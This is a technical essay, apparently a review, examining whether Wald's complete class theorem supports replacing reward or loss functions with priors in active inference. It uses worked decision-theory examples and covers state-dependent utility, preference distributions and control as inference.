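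Clinical authors have made the broadest claims. Coherence therapy is a form of psychotherapy in which therapist and client look for the implicit belief that makes a symptom necessary. Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, uses the theorem to support this approach. He writes that its results suggest that for any behaviour, including pathological behaviour, there is a prior belief that makes it Bayes-optimal. This statement omits both the loss function and the condition that the behaviour be admissible. For example, the commuter who could drive, cycle or take transit could also stay at home, with a loss of 25 in rain and in sun, but no belief about the weather makes that the best choice.

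A patient's beliefs include a likelihood as well as a prior over states. Wald holds the likelihood fixed, and letting it vary explains more behaviour. For example, the passenger who does the opposite of what the board shows would be behaving sensibly if she believed that the board was usually wrong. This doesn't explain the commuter's behaviour, though, because an act with a higher loss than the alternatives in every state can be explained only by changing the losses.

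*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review of similar ideas in psychiatry, includes the utility function in its version of the claim, that any behaviour fits some set of priors and some utility function. It treats this as a problem because some behaviour surely comes from inference that has broken down, as in drug-induced psychosis or dementia. A clinician therefore can't tell from a good fit whether a patient reasons well from a strange model or reasons badly, or separate the patient's beliefs from their desires. Suppose two people always climb eight floors to avoid the lift. One thinks that lifts get stuck once in every ten rides. The other knows that it happens once in many thousands, but finds the thought of being trapped unbearable. A therapist who took the theorem to guarantee a faulty belief would look for one in both people, though accurate statistics might cure the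 first and would not help the second.

Wei uses the theorem more carefully. He first proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that minimises expected free energy comes closer to the best reward-seeking policy than one that ignores the value of information. He then adds that "one reading" of the theorem, on which some prior fits any reward function and any choices, might have led us to expect a connection. This reading also leaves out admissibility, so the commuter is a counterexample. It doesn't eliminate rewards either, because it takes the reward function as given and looks for a prior to go with it. Wei cites Wald's 1947 paper and Brown's 1981 paper, as does *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022).

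Wei also remarks that "Bayes optimal" in active inference may include maximising information gain and the range of states visited, as well as utility. Wald's theorem is only about expected loss, so it would have to be proved again for a criterion that includes a separate preference for information.

Statisticians have stated the theorem in forms close to Wald's. *On Experiments* (2025) explains that picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior over the unknown and minimising expected loss under that prior.

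| Source | Which behaviour | What must exist | What happens to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daunizeau and colleagues, 2010 | admissible rules, later any rule | a prior and a loss | the experimenter estimates it |
| Friston and colleagues, 2012 | admissible rules | a prior and a cost function | a prior over transitions replaces it |
| *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* | any behaviour | priors and a utility function | it remains, as utility |
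| Isomura and colleagues, 2022 | admissible rules, hence any network that minimises a cost | a generative model with priors | it becomes part of the model |
| Chamberlin, 2023 | any behaviour | a prior | it is absent from the claim |
| Wei, 2024 | any choices | a prior | it is given in advance |
| *On Experiments*, 2025 | admissible rules | a prior over the unknown | it is given in advance |

A version that covers any behaviour is trivial if the loss can vary and false if it can't.

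### The argument, premise by premise

None of these authors sets out the argument against rewards as a proof. Pieced together from the citations, it would go like this:

1. The agent's behaviour is admissible.
2. Any admissible behaviour is Bayes-optimal for some prior and some loss.
3. The loss can be absorbed into the prior.
4. So a reward function is dispensable.

The first premise has no definite meaning until someone specifies a loss. It is then an empirical claim, and often a doubtful one. For example, if the loss is total squared error, reporting the raw readings of three or more unrelated quantities is an inadmissible rule, yet plenty of sensible people do it. In the 2012 construction, the premise is true by design because the policy solves a reward problem. But then the theorem is not needed, because its use is to find a prior for a rule that came from somewhere else, and here we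 already know which beliefs and rewards the policy is optimal for.

The second premise is nearly the complete class theorem, but it contains the phrase "some loss", whereas Wald fixes the loss and then finds a prior. If both the loss and the prior can vary, every decision rule satisfies the premise. To have any content, the premise must therefore specify a loss function from the start.

The third premise is not part of the theorem. Friston and colleagues rely on the fact that many pairs of prior and loss lead to the same decisions, so one can be traded against the other. It would help their case if one of these pairs consisted of a prior alone. But the closest Wald's framework comes to having no loss is a constant loss, under which the prior cannot favour any behaviour over another. Trading may reduce the loss's role in determining decisions, as it did for Anna, but it cannot eliminate that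 role.

Friston and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different kind of prior. In Wald's framework, the passenger's prior is about which platform the train leaves from, whereas in active inference she has a prior belief that she will be on the train. States in Wald's framework don't depend on acts, so if the second belief replaced the first, a passenger who was 99% sure of catching the train would be sure of it whatever she did, and might as well stay in the café. The belief gives her a reason to go to the platform only if she also follows the rule of acting to make her predictions come true. That rule distinguishes active inference from ordinary Bayesian decision theory, and Wald's theorem doesn't imply it.

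Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion could mean two things. It might mean that the agent can use its beliefs to choose, without a reward function. The lizard that we gave a finished solution shows that this is possible, at least when its actions have definite results. Or it might mean that nobody needs a reward function to explain why the lizard has those beliefs rather than others, but in our example we needed one. Friston and colleagues would say that evolution could have shaped the beliefs directly, without anyone writing down a reward. That may be so, but it is a hypothesis about biology, and its plausibility doesn't depend on which statistical rules are admissible.

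### The theorem as motivation

This may read too much into a few sentences. Friston and colleagues say only that the possibility of replacing cost functions with priors "is related to" the theorem, and that the duality is resolved "in one sense". Isomura and colleagues construct the model that the theorem leaves unspecified. Wei's result doesn't depend on the theorem, which he mentions at the end as something that might have suggested the result. The most charitable interpretation is that Wald's theorem encourages the project by showing that, in one well-understood setting, an admissible rule can be described by a prior without losing anything, once the loss is fixed. Whether the loss can also be described as a prior depends on a separate construction, which needs its own justification.

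In *The anatomy of choice* (2013), Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues give the agent a prior belief that it will choose whichever course of action brings the final states it can reach closest to those it believes it should occupy. They define the utility of a final state as the logarithm of its prior probability. They argue that a state's value is a consequence of behaviour rather than its cause, since we call states valuable because the agent keeps visiting them. But they also describe their scheme as a special case of a more general, utility-based scheme due to Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun. A reader could fairly take the 2013 paper as a proposal about which utility functions to use.

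*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds two kinds of prior to an ordinary generative model, one for the future states the agent desires and others that reward informative courses of action. The latter are chosen so that minimising the variational free energy of the enlarged model favours plans with low expected free energy, with a penalty for changing beliefs. The proof is a calculation with these priors and does not use admissibility.

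*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of active inference as maximising the evidence for a "generative model of rewarded behaviour", subject to constraints that come from costs. The agent learns to play a small arcade game by building such a model from experience. Rewards mark states that it will seek out again, and punishments rule out transitions, so it never plans a route through them. It then works backwards from the goals to find the shortest permitted route from any state. Unlike in 2012, the agent isn't given a finished policy. But it still has to be told which states are rewarding and which are costly, and the model it learns depends on what it is told.

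Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, examines the claim that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference. Some proponents support it by saying that one could in theory rewrite any reinforcement learning algorithm as an active inference algorithm. Kuhn starts from an agent that maximises expected utility and finds that one has to add a limit, measured as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, on how far deliberation can move the agent from its initial expectations. If the preference distribution also doesn't depend on the action taken, he finds that this agent behaves identically to an active inference agent when both can see the state of the world, and slightly differently when they have to infer it.

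## How far a loss can be moved into the prior

Friston and colleagues write that cost functions "can be absorbed into prior beliefs", by which they mean beliefs about how one state follows another. In Wald's framework, the prior is about which state is the true one, and how much is at stake in each state can be moved from the loss into that prior exactly. Some loss always remains, because the prior cannot represent which act is better in each state.

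### Trading one factor for the other

An agent who has seen an observation o picks the act with the lowest expected loss under her posterior. The p(o) in its denominator affects every act alike, so she is in effect minimising the first line below, where π(s) is her prior. Now choose a positive number w(s) for each state. Multiply the loss by it, divide the prior by it, and divide the new prior by its total, Z = Σ π(s)/w(s), so that it sums to one:

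Σ p(o | s) π(s) L(s, a)

π′(s) = π(s) / (w(s) Z),  L′(s, a) = w(s) L(s, a)

Σ p(o | s) π′(s) L′(s, a) = (1/Z) Σ p(o | s) π(s) L(s, a)

The factors w(s) cancel, and Z depends on neither the act nor the observation. An agent with the new prior and the new loss therefore ranks the acts the same way as the first agent, whatever the data.

John and Anna don't match this closely. They agree about a test that is right 95% of the time, but if the test were right only 89% of the time, Anna would take the treatment after a positive result and John would refuse it.

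For an exact match, suppose two passengers read the departure board that is right 80% of the time. Ruth thinks the two platforms are equally likely. She loses 9 if she misses a train from platform 1, because it is the last of the evening, and 1 if she misses a train from platform 2, because another follows soon. Tom loses 1 if he misses the train from either platform, but he is 90% sure it leaves from platform 1. Ruth's prior times her loss is 4.5 for platform 1 and 0.5 for platform 2, and Tom's is 0.9 and 0.1, so the ratio is nine to one for both.

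| Board shows | Passenger | Probability of platform 1 | Expected loss from going to platform 1 | Expected loss from going to platform 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth | 0.80 | 0.20 | 7.20 |
| 1 | Tom | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Ruth | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | Tom | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Ruth and Tom both go to platform 1 whatever the board shows. When it shows platform 2, going there has 2.25 times the expected loss of going to platform 1 for each of them. If a second, independent board also showed platform 2, both would go to platform 2.

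Bayesian decision theory uses the prior, the likelihood and the loss only through their product, so a statistician who worries about a badly chosen prior has just as much reason to worry about a badly chosen loss. The statistician Herman Rubin drew attention to the link between prior and loss in 1987. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, call his remark "unfortunately ignored". Spanos (2012), in *Why the Decision-Theoretic Perspective Misrepresents Frequentist Inference*, calls the prior and the loss "perfect substitutes" with respect to any positive weight on the states, and says that in practice a statistician can attach the weight to whichever makes the calculation easier.

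The likelihood is part of the product too, but it is harder to substitute for the loss. Suppose a third passenger has an even prior and loses 1 for either mistake. No belief about the board's reliability could make her prefer platform 1 whichever signal she sees. Her two posteriors for platform 1, weighted by how likely she thinks each signal is, must average to her prior of 0.5, so they can't both be above 0.5.

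### A bet that separates Ruth from Tom

Just after the board shows platform 2, a stranger offers each passenger an even one-pound bet on which platform the train will leave from, and lets them choose the side. Ruth gives platform 1 a probability of 0.2, so she backs platform 2 and expects to gain 60 pence. Tom gives platform 1 a probability of 0.69, so he backs it and expects to gain about 38 pence. Their choice of platform had hidden this large difference in belief, which the bet reveals because its stakes are the same whichever platform the train leaves from.

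The stakes are the same in pounds, but they may not be worth the same to Ruth. Suppose she is short of cash on evenings when hers is the last train, so a pound is worth more to her then. If it is worth more than four times as much, she will back platform 1 even though she thinks it unlikely. If it is worth exactly nine times as much, she and Tom will make the same choice in every small bet the stranger could offer.

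### What stays in the loss

The factor w(s) can differ between states, but it must be positive and the same for every act within a state, so it can't change which act is best in a state. Given strong enough evidence that her train leaves from platform 1, a passenger who wants to catch it will go there, unless her prior rules that platform out. A passenger who wants to miss it will go to the other platform. Behaviour therefore depends on the direction of the loss, and no prior that leaves both platforms possible can reverse that direction.

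With more than two acts, a change of prior also leaves the relative spacing of the losses within each state unchanged. Suppose the commuter can drive, take transit or cycle, with losses of 3, 5 and 8 in the rain. Doubling these losses has the same effect as raising the probability of rain from 1/2 to 2/3, and either change makes her drive instead of taking transit. But if only the loss for transit in the rain rises, from 5 to 6.5, there is no longer any prior under which transit is the best choice. No change of prior could have had that effect.

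We could also add a constant to all the losses in one state, as if rain made her miserable however she travelled. This changes none of her choices and needs no adjustment to the prior. Much of how a person feels about a state therefore never affects her choices between acts.

Only the scale of the losses in each state, one number per state, can therefore move into the prior. For a choice between two acts, that scale is nearly all the information in the loss. Ruth's loss reduces to Tom's, which records only which platform is right and treats all mistakes as equal, and the rest moves into her prior. The loss must still record which platform is right, because if it were constant, no prior could favour one act over the other.

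We can move a prior into the loss more completely than we can move a loss into the prior. For example, we can turn Tom into Ruth by giving him an even prior and multiplying his loss for missing the train from platform 1 by nine. With finitely many states, the same method makes any prior uniform, and if the agent thinks a state impossible, her loss in that state becomes zero whatever she does. We could therefore use the duality to eliminate beliefs, but not losses.

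With infinitely many states, moving a factor from the loss into the prior may not leave a probability distribution. In the example of the coin tossed three times, a statistician estimates the probability of heads, p, by the number of heads divided by three. Under squared error, it took two priors in succession to produce this rule. A single prior that treats all values of p as equally likely produces it if we divide the squared error by p(1 − p), which makes errors about very biased coins more serious. To return to plain squared error, we would have to move the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) into the prior. Its total over all values of p is infinite, so no rescaling can make it a probability distribution. The loss and the prior are therefore what Spanos calls "perfect substitutes" only when this total, Z, is finite.

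The lizard influences whether it is warm, but its problem can be described with states it doesn't influence if each state lists what would happen under each act. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) uses such states to study utilities that can depend on what the other decisions would have led to. It shows that comparisons within a state fix only the product of utility and probability, so the preferences identify neither. Even when the probabilities are known, these comparisons determine the utility only up to an added amount that may differ between states.

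The lizard can stay or crawl, and each act would leave it warm or cold, so there are four possible states. In two of them both acts have the same result, so the lizard's choice depends on the other two, one where only crawling would warm it and one where only staying would. If being cold is more dangerous in the first of these, we can move the extra danger into the prior by making that state more probable. The prior then exaggerates the chance that only crawling would warm the lizard. But a lizard that didn't mind the cold would have no reason to crawl under any prior over these four states.

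### Rubin's weights

In the same 1987 paper, Rubin tried to find axioms for rational choice weak enough to allow non-Bayesian behaviour. Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991) reports that Rubin "failed", because his axioms still imply maximising a weighted average of utility over states. However, the weights need not be probabilities.

Rubin starts from a set of acts and a rule that gives the acts, or random mixtures of acts, that a person would choose from any menu of them. Among other things, his axioms require that she can always choose something from a small menu, and that if we shorten a menu without removing what she chose, she chooses it again. Another axiom, which Rubin called "nature isn't against you", requires her to settle each of several problems independently of the others if chance will decide which one she faces. Together with two technical axioms about infinite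 menus and continuity, these axioms give her a utility function for each known state of the world. One more axiom, equivalent to a principle in Leonard Savage's 1954 system, makes her overall utility when the state is uncertain a weighted sum of her utilities for the separate states.

The weights are not probabilities because each state's utility has its own arbitrary unit. If U₁ describes Ruth's choices when she knows the train leaves from platform 1, so does 9U₁. If we replace U₁ with 9U₁, its weight must fall to a ninth of what it was to represent the same preferences. Rubin compared this to the problem of adding up the welfare of different people. Knowing how each person ranks the options doesn't give us a common unit for comparing how much two people want something. Ruth's utilities for the platform-1 and platform-2 states lack a common unit in the same way.

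Rubin did not think this affected how one ought to choose. His agent still maximises overall utility, and in his view she can remain Bayesian without being able to split that utility into belief and desire. She can still use a separate prior and loss, or add an axiom that separates them. For a statistician who wants a good rule, that may be all that matters. According to Spanos, Wald brought priors into his theory in 1939 only because they were useful for proving theorems. The split matters much more to a theory that treats the prior as something in an animal's brain.

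Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective view of probability, would have denied that a person's prior could be indeterminate or unknown to her. Wechsler quotes his view that prior probabilities express one's own belief, which "cannot be unknown to oneself". Rubin, by contrast, allowed that a person might not know her own true overall utility function. On de Finetti's view, Ruth could tell us that she thinks the platforms equally likely, but we would then be relying on what she says as well as on what she chooses.

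### Assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state

Savage's system gives a unique prior. It requires a person's ranking of prizes to be the same in every state, and Ruth's is, since she prefers a pound to nothing wherever the train leaves from. The uniqueness also depends on a stronger assumption, which economists call state-independent utility, that each prize has the same utility in every state. If a pound is worth as much to Ruth on one evening as on another, the stranger's bets measure her beliefs. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, however, the axioms don't imply this assumption, which is therefore "devoid of behavioral content". Without the assumption, infinitely many priors fit the same preferences. Even if a probability measure correctly describes someone's beliefs, Savage's theorem may pick out a different one.

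The assumption is often implausible, as well as untestable from choices. Suppose a woman can bet on whether her husband will recover from an illness. She gives him a 30% chance, but money would be worth five times as much to her if he lived. Offered an even bet, she bets on his recovery, because 0.3 × 5 is more than 0.7. An observer who assumes that money is worth the same to her either way will wrongly conclude that she thinks he is at least as likely to recover as not. Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage in 1971. Savage agreed that the difficulty was serious but was willing to live with it until something better came along.

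The observer could reasonably describe the wife's prizes more finely, treating a pound with a living husband and a pound as a widow as different outcomes. But Savage's method needs prizes that someone could offer in every state, and nobody can offer her a pound with a living husband in the state where he dies.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the assumption may not pick out a single prior, because someone has to decide which prizes count as constant. In their example, the states are exchange rates. Suppose that next month a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and that an investor is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays a dollar in the second. If a dollar has constant value to her, she thinks the two rates are equally likely. But the first ticket's payoff is worth one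 euro and the second's is worth half a euro, so if a euro has constant value to her, she thinks the second rate is twice as likely as the first. Both descriptions give her a state-independent utility and a unique prior, but the probability of the first rate is 1/2 under the dollar description and 1/3 under the euro description.

### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

Schervish and colleagues proposed a remedy that doesn't assume any prize has constant value. They would ask people to compare hypothetical gambles in which a separate chance device settles both the prize and the state. Ruth, for instance, would compare a pound on a platform-1 evening with a pound on a platform-2 evening, supposing a coin could decide which evening it was. Her answer would reveal the relative worth of a pound in the two states, which ordinary bets don't reveal. However, nobody can actually offer her that gamble,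 because a coin can't determine which platform the train uses.

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas 2023, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026) instead adds a second uncertain fact, a proxy, in which the person has no stake once the original state is known. For the wife, the proxy might be whether her husband received a new drug or the standard one, assuming she cares about the drug only because of its effect on his health. Bets about the drug that count only if he recovers are all settled in one state, so the changing value of money can't distort them. The same is true of bets that count only if he dies. These bets reveal what she believes about the drug in each case, and Tsakas shows that those beliefs are enough to work out what she believes about the original state. For example, if a fair coin decided which drug he got, her overall probability that he got the new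 one must be 50%. If she thinks he is 85% likely to have got the new drug given that he recovers, and 35% likely given that he dies, she must give him a 30% chance of recovery.

Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Without them, one has to add assumptions about the subject, as Daunizeau and colleagues do. Economists have commonly held that the problem can be solved only if the person can influence which state occurs, as the wife could if she were able to pay for a better surgeon. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, argues that it can be solved even without such influence. He also rejects the view that the problem affects every model of belief equally.

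## Utility as the logarithm of a prior over outcomes

A prior over states can replace only the scale of the losses in each state, because it can't encode which act is better there. A prior over outcomes can encode this by giving good outcomes a higher probability than bad ones. Active inference uses priors over outcomes, and two lines of algebra convert almost any utility function into such a prior.

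### The identity

Give each outcome a probability that rises exponentially with its utility:

P(o) = exp(λU(o)) / Z,  Z = Σ exp(λU(o))

Here λ is a positive number, the scale factor, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. P is the agent's preference distribution. Taking logarithms gives ln P(o) = λU(o) − ln Z. Now average both sides over the forecast distribution Q(o | a), which is what the agent predicts will happen if it takes action a:

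Σ Q(o | a) ln P(o) = λ Σ Q(o | a) U(o) − ln Z

The left-hand side is the action's pragmatic value. The right-hand side is its expected utility multiplied by a positive number, minus a constant that is the same for every action. So pragmatic value and expected utility rank the actions in the same order. Pragmatic value is also the negative of the average surprise of the forecast outcomes under P. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore minimises average surprise, if we measure surprise against its preferences.

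Suppose a passenger assigns a utility of 2 to getting home on the early train, 1 to getting home on the late train and 0 to being stranded. With λ = 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability under P | Doubled utility | Probability under P after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early train | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.867 |
| Late train | 1 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.117 |
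| Stranded | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.016 |

Suppose a traveller assigns a utility of 2 to catching the early train, 1 to catching the late train and 0 to being stranded. She can wait for the late train, which is certain to come, or run for the early one. If she runs, she has a 60% chance of the early train, a 10% chance of the late one and a 30% chance of being stranded. Waiting has an expected utility of 1 and running has 1.3. Subtracting 2.41, the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated utilities (11.11), gives their pragmatic values, or expected log prior probabilities, of −1.41 and −1.11. If all the utilities are doubled, the pragmatic values become −2.14 and −1.54. The gap doubles, and running is still better.

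Only an exponential prior preserves her preferences over every lottery. Two sets of utilities rank all lotteries the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so ln P must equal λU plus a constant, which is fixed because probabilities sum to one. Suppose we instead made the probabilities proportional to 3, 2 and 1, her utilities plus one. A dash with a 55% chance of the early train and a 45% chance of being stranded has an expected utility of 1.1, against 1 for waiting, so she should dash. But its expected log probability is −1.19, against −1.10 for waiting, so she would wait if she maximized expected log probability.

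The mapping also runs backwards. Any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability defines a utility function, ln P.

### The unit of utility

Utility has no natural zero, but this doesn't matter here because adding a constant to every utility multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which Z cancels. The lack of a natural unit is a problem, because utility theory treats the passenger's original and doubled utilities as the same preferences, yet the odds of the early train against being stranded are about 7 to 1 with the original utilities and 55 to 1 with the doubled ones.

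In *Active inference*, Sajid and colleagues write that log preferences are defined "only to within an additive constant". This makes the choice of zero arbitrary but doesn't fix the unit, λ. A person's choices between lotteries can't determine λ either, so it has to come from somewhere else. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* interprets λ as the person's sensitivity to reward, meaning how strongly her prior beliefs about outcomes respond to, say, an extra pound. The model has a separate parameter for her confidence that she can reach her goals. On this view, psychologists could in principle measure reward sensitivity outside the task at hand.

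λ does not affect the choices of an agent that considers only pragmatic value, but it matters when the agent also seeks information or tries to match its preference distribution.

### Which utilities have a preference distribution

With finitely many outcomes and finite utilities, P always exists. With infinitely many outcomes, Z may be infinite. For example, someone who is indifferent between all the whole numbers has a constant utility, so Z is the sum of infinitely many copies of the same positive number. Z is also infinite for any bounded utility function over infinitely many separate outcomes, because every term is at least as large as some fixed positive number. The same is true for someone who always wants one more pound, if there is no upper limit. Probabilities that sum to one must shrink towards zero along an infinite list, so P can exist only if utility falls towards minus infinity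 along that list.

Whether the prior exists can depend on the unit of utility. Suppose outcome n has utility −ln n. If λ = 1, the terms of Z are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., which sum to infinity, so the prior can't be normalized. If λ = 2, the terms are 1, 1/4, 1/9, ..., which sum to about 1.64, so the prior exists.

When exp(λU(o)) can't be normalised, the usual repair is to add a base distribution B and set P(o) proportional to B(o) exp(λU(o)). Then ln P includes ln B as well as utility. Suppose that each extra pound adds 0.5 to someone's utility, that λ = 1, and that B halves with each extra pound. P now exists, but it falls by a factor of about 0.82 per pound, so an agent that maximised the expected logarithm of P would turn money down. To recover its original preferences, it would have to maximise the expected logarithm of P/B, so its utility is no longer just the log prior.

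Continuous outcomes bring a similar difficulty, because P is then a density, and a density depends on how we describe the outcome. For example, a farmer might be indifferent between all square fields with sides of 100 to 200 metres. His preference density is flat over side length, but the same distribution has a density over area that falls as the area grows, so its logarithm favours small fields. We have to choose which description counts as neutral, which amounts to choosing a base distribution.

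An outcome with zero probability has a utility of minus infinity. If the passenger assigns zero probability to being stranded, a plan with a one-in-a-thousand risk of it scores minus infinity, just like a plan that is certain to strand her. If every plan carries some risk of stranding her, she can't rank them. Finite utilities never produce a zero probability, and the standard axioms of expected utility theory rule out infinite utilities.

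### Rewards that arrive over time

When rewards arrive step by step, the outcome is a whole path through the states. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023) defines a path's probability as proportional to the exponential of λ times its total reward. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the path's probability is the product of the preference probabilities of its states.

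The prior can also represent discounting if preferences flatten with time. If rewards one step later count half as much, the passenger's utilities of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and her preference probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes an alternative that makes the discount part of the agent's beliefs about the world. With a discount factor γ, the agent assumes that each action has a probability of 1 − γ of leading to a state from which nothing further happens.

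Da Costa and colleagues attach rewards to states. Rewarding an action, or a move between states, requires larger states that record the previous state, the action and the current state. The lizard with a burrow, a path and a rock has three places but seven possible moves, counting staying put, so seven enlarged states are enough. If the reward depends on everything the lizard has done, each state must contain the full history. Starting from the burrow, there are twelve possible histories after three moves, and the number more than doubles with each further move. Rosas and colleagues point out that the full history can always be used as the state, but the result may be no easier to compute with than the original problem.

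### Where the theorem gets the credit

The identity is sometimes credited to Wald. In an online discussion of Friston's work in 2018, someone asked how a probability distribution could be the same thing as a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. One participant answered with the exponential mapping. Another objected that rescaling utilities preserves their meaning but changes the resulting distribution.

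The critic also offered a counterexample. One outcome has a utility of 0.001 and the other 0, so the preference distribution P gives them almost equal probability. Action A produces the better outcome 99% of the time and action B 50% of the time, so A is the better choice. The critic scored each action by averaging the logarithm of its forecast over P, which gives −2.31 for A and −0.69 for B and so favours B. The identity instead averages the logarithm of P over the forecast, which favours A by its advantage in expected utility, about 0.0005. The critic knew that swapping the two distributions would favour A, but objected that inference doesn't normally work that way. The first participant agreed that determining behaviour requires a temperature, the inverse of λ, as well as preferences.

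A third participant was asked whether there were priors that no utility function could represent, or utility functions that no prior could represent. They said there were none, because the complete class theorem makes the two equivalent as long as utility does not grow too fast. They later restated this condition as a requirement that utility be bounded.

Wald's theorem uses a fixed loss and a prior over states, and does not involve exponentials or priors over outcomes. The identity between utility and the log of a prior over outcomes follows from taking logarithms, without the theorem. A bounded utility over infinitely many separate outcomes has no corresponding preference distribution, so boundedness is not the right condition for the identity. The theorem and the identity are easy to confuse because Friston and colleagues introduce the theorem just after showing how priors can replace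 cost functions.

### What the agent expects and what it prefers

The preference distribution and the forecast are both probability distributions over the same outcomes, but the first encodes how rewarding each outcome is and the second gives how likely it is under a given plan. The lizard starts in its burrow with three moves to make, and earns 5 for each move that ends on the rock, 1 for the burrow and 0 for the path. With λ = 1, its preference distribution gives the rock a probability of 0.976 at each step. The preference probability of being on the rock after every one of the three moves is therefore 0.93, although the lizard can't reach the rock in one move. The best route it can take, to the path and then to the rock for two moves, has a preference probability of less than 0.01, but its forecast probability is 1 if the lizard chooses that route and its moves never fail.

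No one could hold both the forecast and the preference distribution as beliefs about what will happen. In Da Costa and colleagues' account, the agent updates its forecast with each new observation, but its preferences stay fixed. When the passenger hears that the early train is delayed, her forecast changes, but the 0.665 she assigns to that train in her preference distribution should stay the same, just as the lizard should go on expecting warmth after a run of cold mornings.

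Some systems don't keep goals separate from beliefs about the current state. *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, a 2022 paper on robots, describes a common controller in which the goal enters as a prior over the robot's current state. Suppose an arm is at position 0, its target is at 10, and the controller gives equal weight to its sensor and its goal. The controller will then estimate that the arm is at 5. The paper traces further errors to this bias. For example, a controller that tries to learn how accurate its sensor is will get the wrong answer because it compares the readings with a biased estimate, and it may then have trouble recognising a faulty sensor. The bias comes from this controller's design and is not inherent in active inference.

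Sajid and colleagues let experience change preferences by giving the agent a prior over its own preferences, which it updates with the outcomes it encounters. The agent comes to prefer outcomes it can regularly achieve. They acknowledge that it may settle into behaviour that, in reinforcement learning terms, looks like minimising reward. This makes P behave more like an ordinary belief, but the agent no longer has a fixed reward function for P to represent.

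### Treating success as an observation

Researchers had turned decisions into inference long before active inference. Most of them added an imaginary event, "success", that is more likely when the outcome has higher utility, and then looked for the action that makes success most probable. This method does not change the prior over outcomes.

Cooper (1988), in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams*, wanted to use existing software for probabilistic inference to make decisions. In his example, the evidence gives a hidden condition a probability of 0.62. One action is worth 4 if the condition is present and −1 if it is absent, and the other is worth −3 if it is present and 7 if it is absent. Cooper adds 3 to each value and divides by 10, which gives success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 for the first action and 0 and 1 for the second. Averaging over the hidden condition gives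 a success probability of 0.51 for the first action and 0.38 for the second. Reversing the rescaling gives the expected values, 2.1 and 0.8. Shachter and Peot (1992), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, use the same rescaling and treat success as something the agent has already observed.

Cooper's mapping avoids the problem of units by rescaling values to the range from 0 to 1. It doesn't sum over outcomes, so it can handle infinitely many of them if the values are bounded. But it doesn't suit rewards that arrive over time, because rewards add up over the steps, whereas the probability of succeeding at every step is a product.

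Levine's tutorial therefore sets the probability of success at each step, given the state and action, to exp(r), where r is the reward. The probability of a path, given success at every step, is then proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that rewards must be zero or negative for exp(r) to be a probability, unless one uses weights that need not be probabilities. According to the survey, one attraction of the approach is that the same model can be used both to find the best policy for known rewards and to infer the rewards from observed behaviour.

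Where the exponential is applied affects choices when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the passenger's only alternative to the late train is to run for the early one, which gives her a 30% chance of catching it and otherwise leaves her stranded. Subtracting 2 from her utilities makes them 0 for the early train, −1 for the late train and −2 for being stranded, so the corresponding probabilities of success are 1, 0.37 and 0.14.

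| Encoding | Score for waiting | Score for the dash | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.6 | wait |
| Pragmatic value, with utility as a log prior | −1.41 | −1.81 | wait |
| Probability of success, Cooper's linear mapping | 0.50 | 0.30 | wait |
| Probability of success, exponential mapping | 0.37 | 0.39 | dash |

The exponential version averages exp(r) over the possible results, so one very good result can outweigh several bad ones. A passenger who conditions on success would also believe that a dash had a 76% chance of catching the early train, when the real chance is 30%. Levine warns that this produces risk-seeking behaviour. He proposes keeping fixed the agent's beliefs about how the world responds to its actions, so that inference can change only the actions. The objective is then expected reward, as in the identity, plus a term that favours randomness in the agent's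 choices.

Levine connects this work to several earlier lines of research, including Emanuel Todorov's in the 2000s on a duality between optimal control and estimation. Friston and colleagues mention that Rudolf Kalman, who devised the best-known method for estimating a changing state from noisy data, had already recognised this duality.

*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects that the exponential of a reward is not the probability of any event the agent is uncertain about. The agent is uncertain, for example, about whether the best policy visits a particular state and takes a particular action there, and the probability of that event depends on what the agent has learned so far. Replacing this probability with exp(r) can produce arbitrarily bad posteriors, and agents built this way can do poorly even in simple problems that need sustained exploration.

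Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, argue that the main difference between the two approaches is where they put value. In control as inference, value is in the likelihood of the success event, and the agent's model of the world stays accurate. In active inference, value is in the prior over observations, and they describe the resulting model as biased towards the agent's preferences. This criticism applies most strongly when a single model does both jobs, as in the robot arm. An agent that computes its forecast separately still has an accurate picture of what its actions will do. (Millidge and colleagues' formula makes the logarithm of the prior proportional to exp(r). This looks like a slip, since it would make exp(r) the utility and send the passenger running for the early train.)

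### Walking in circles

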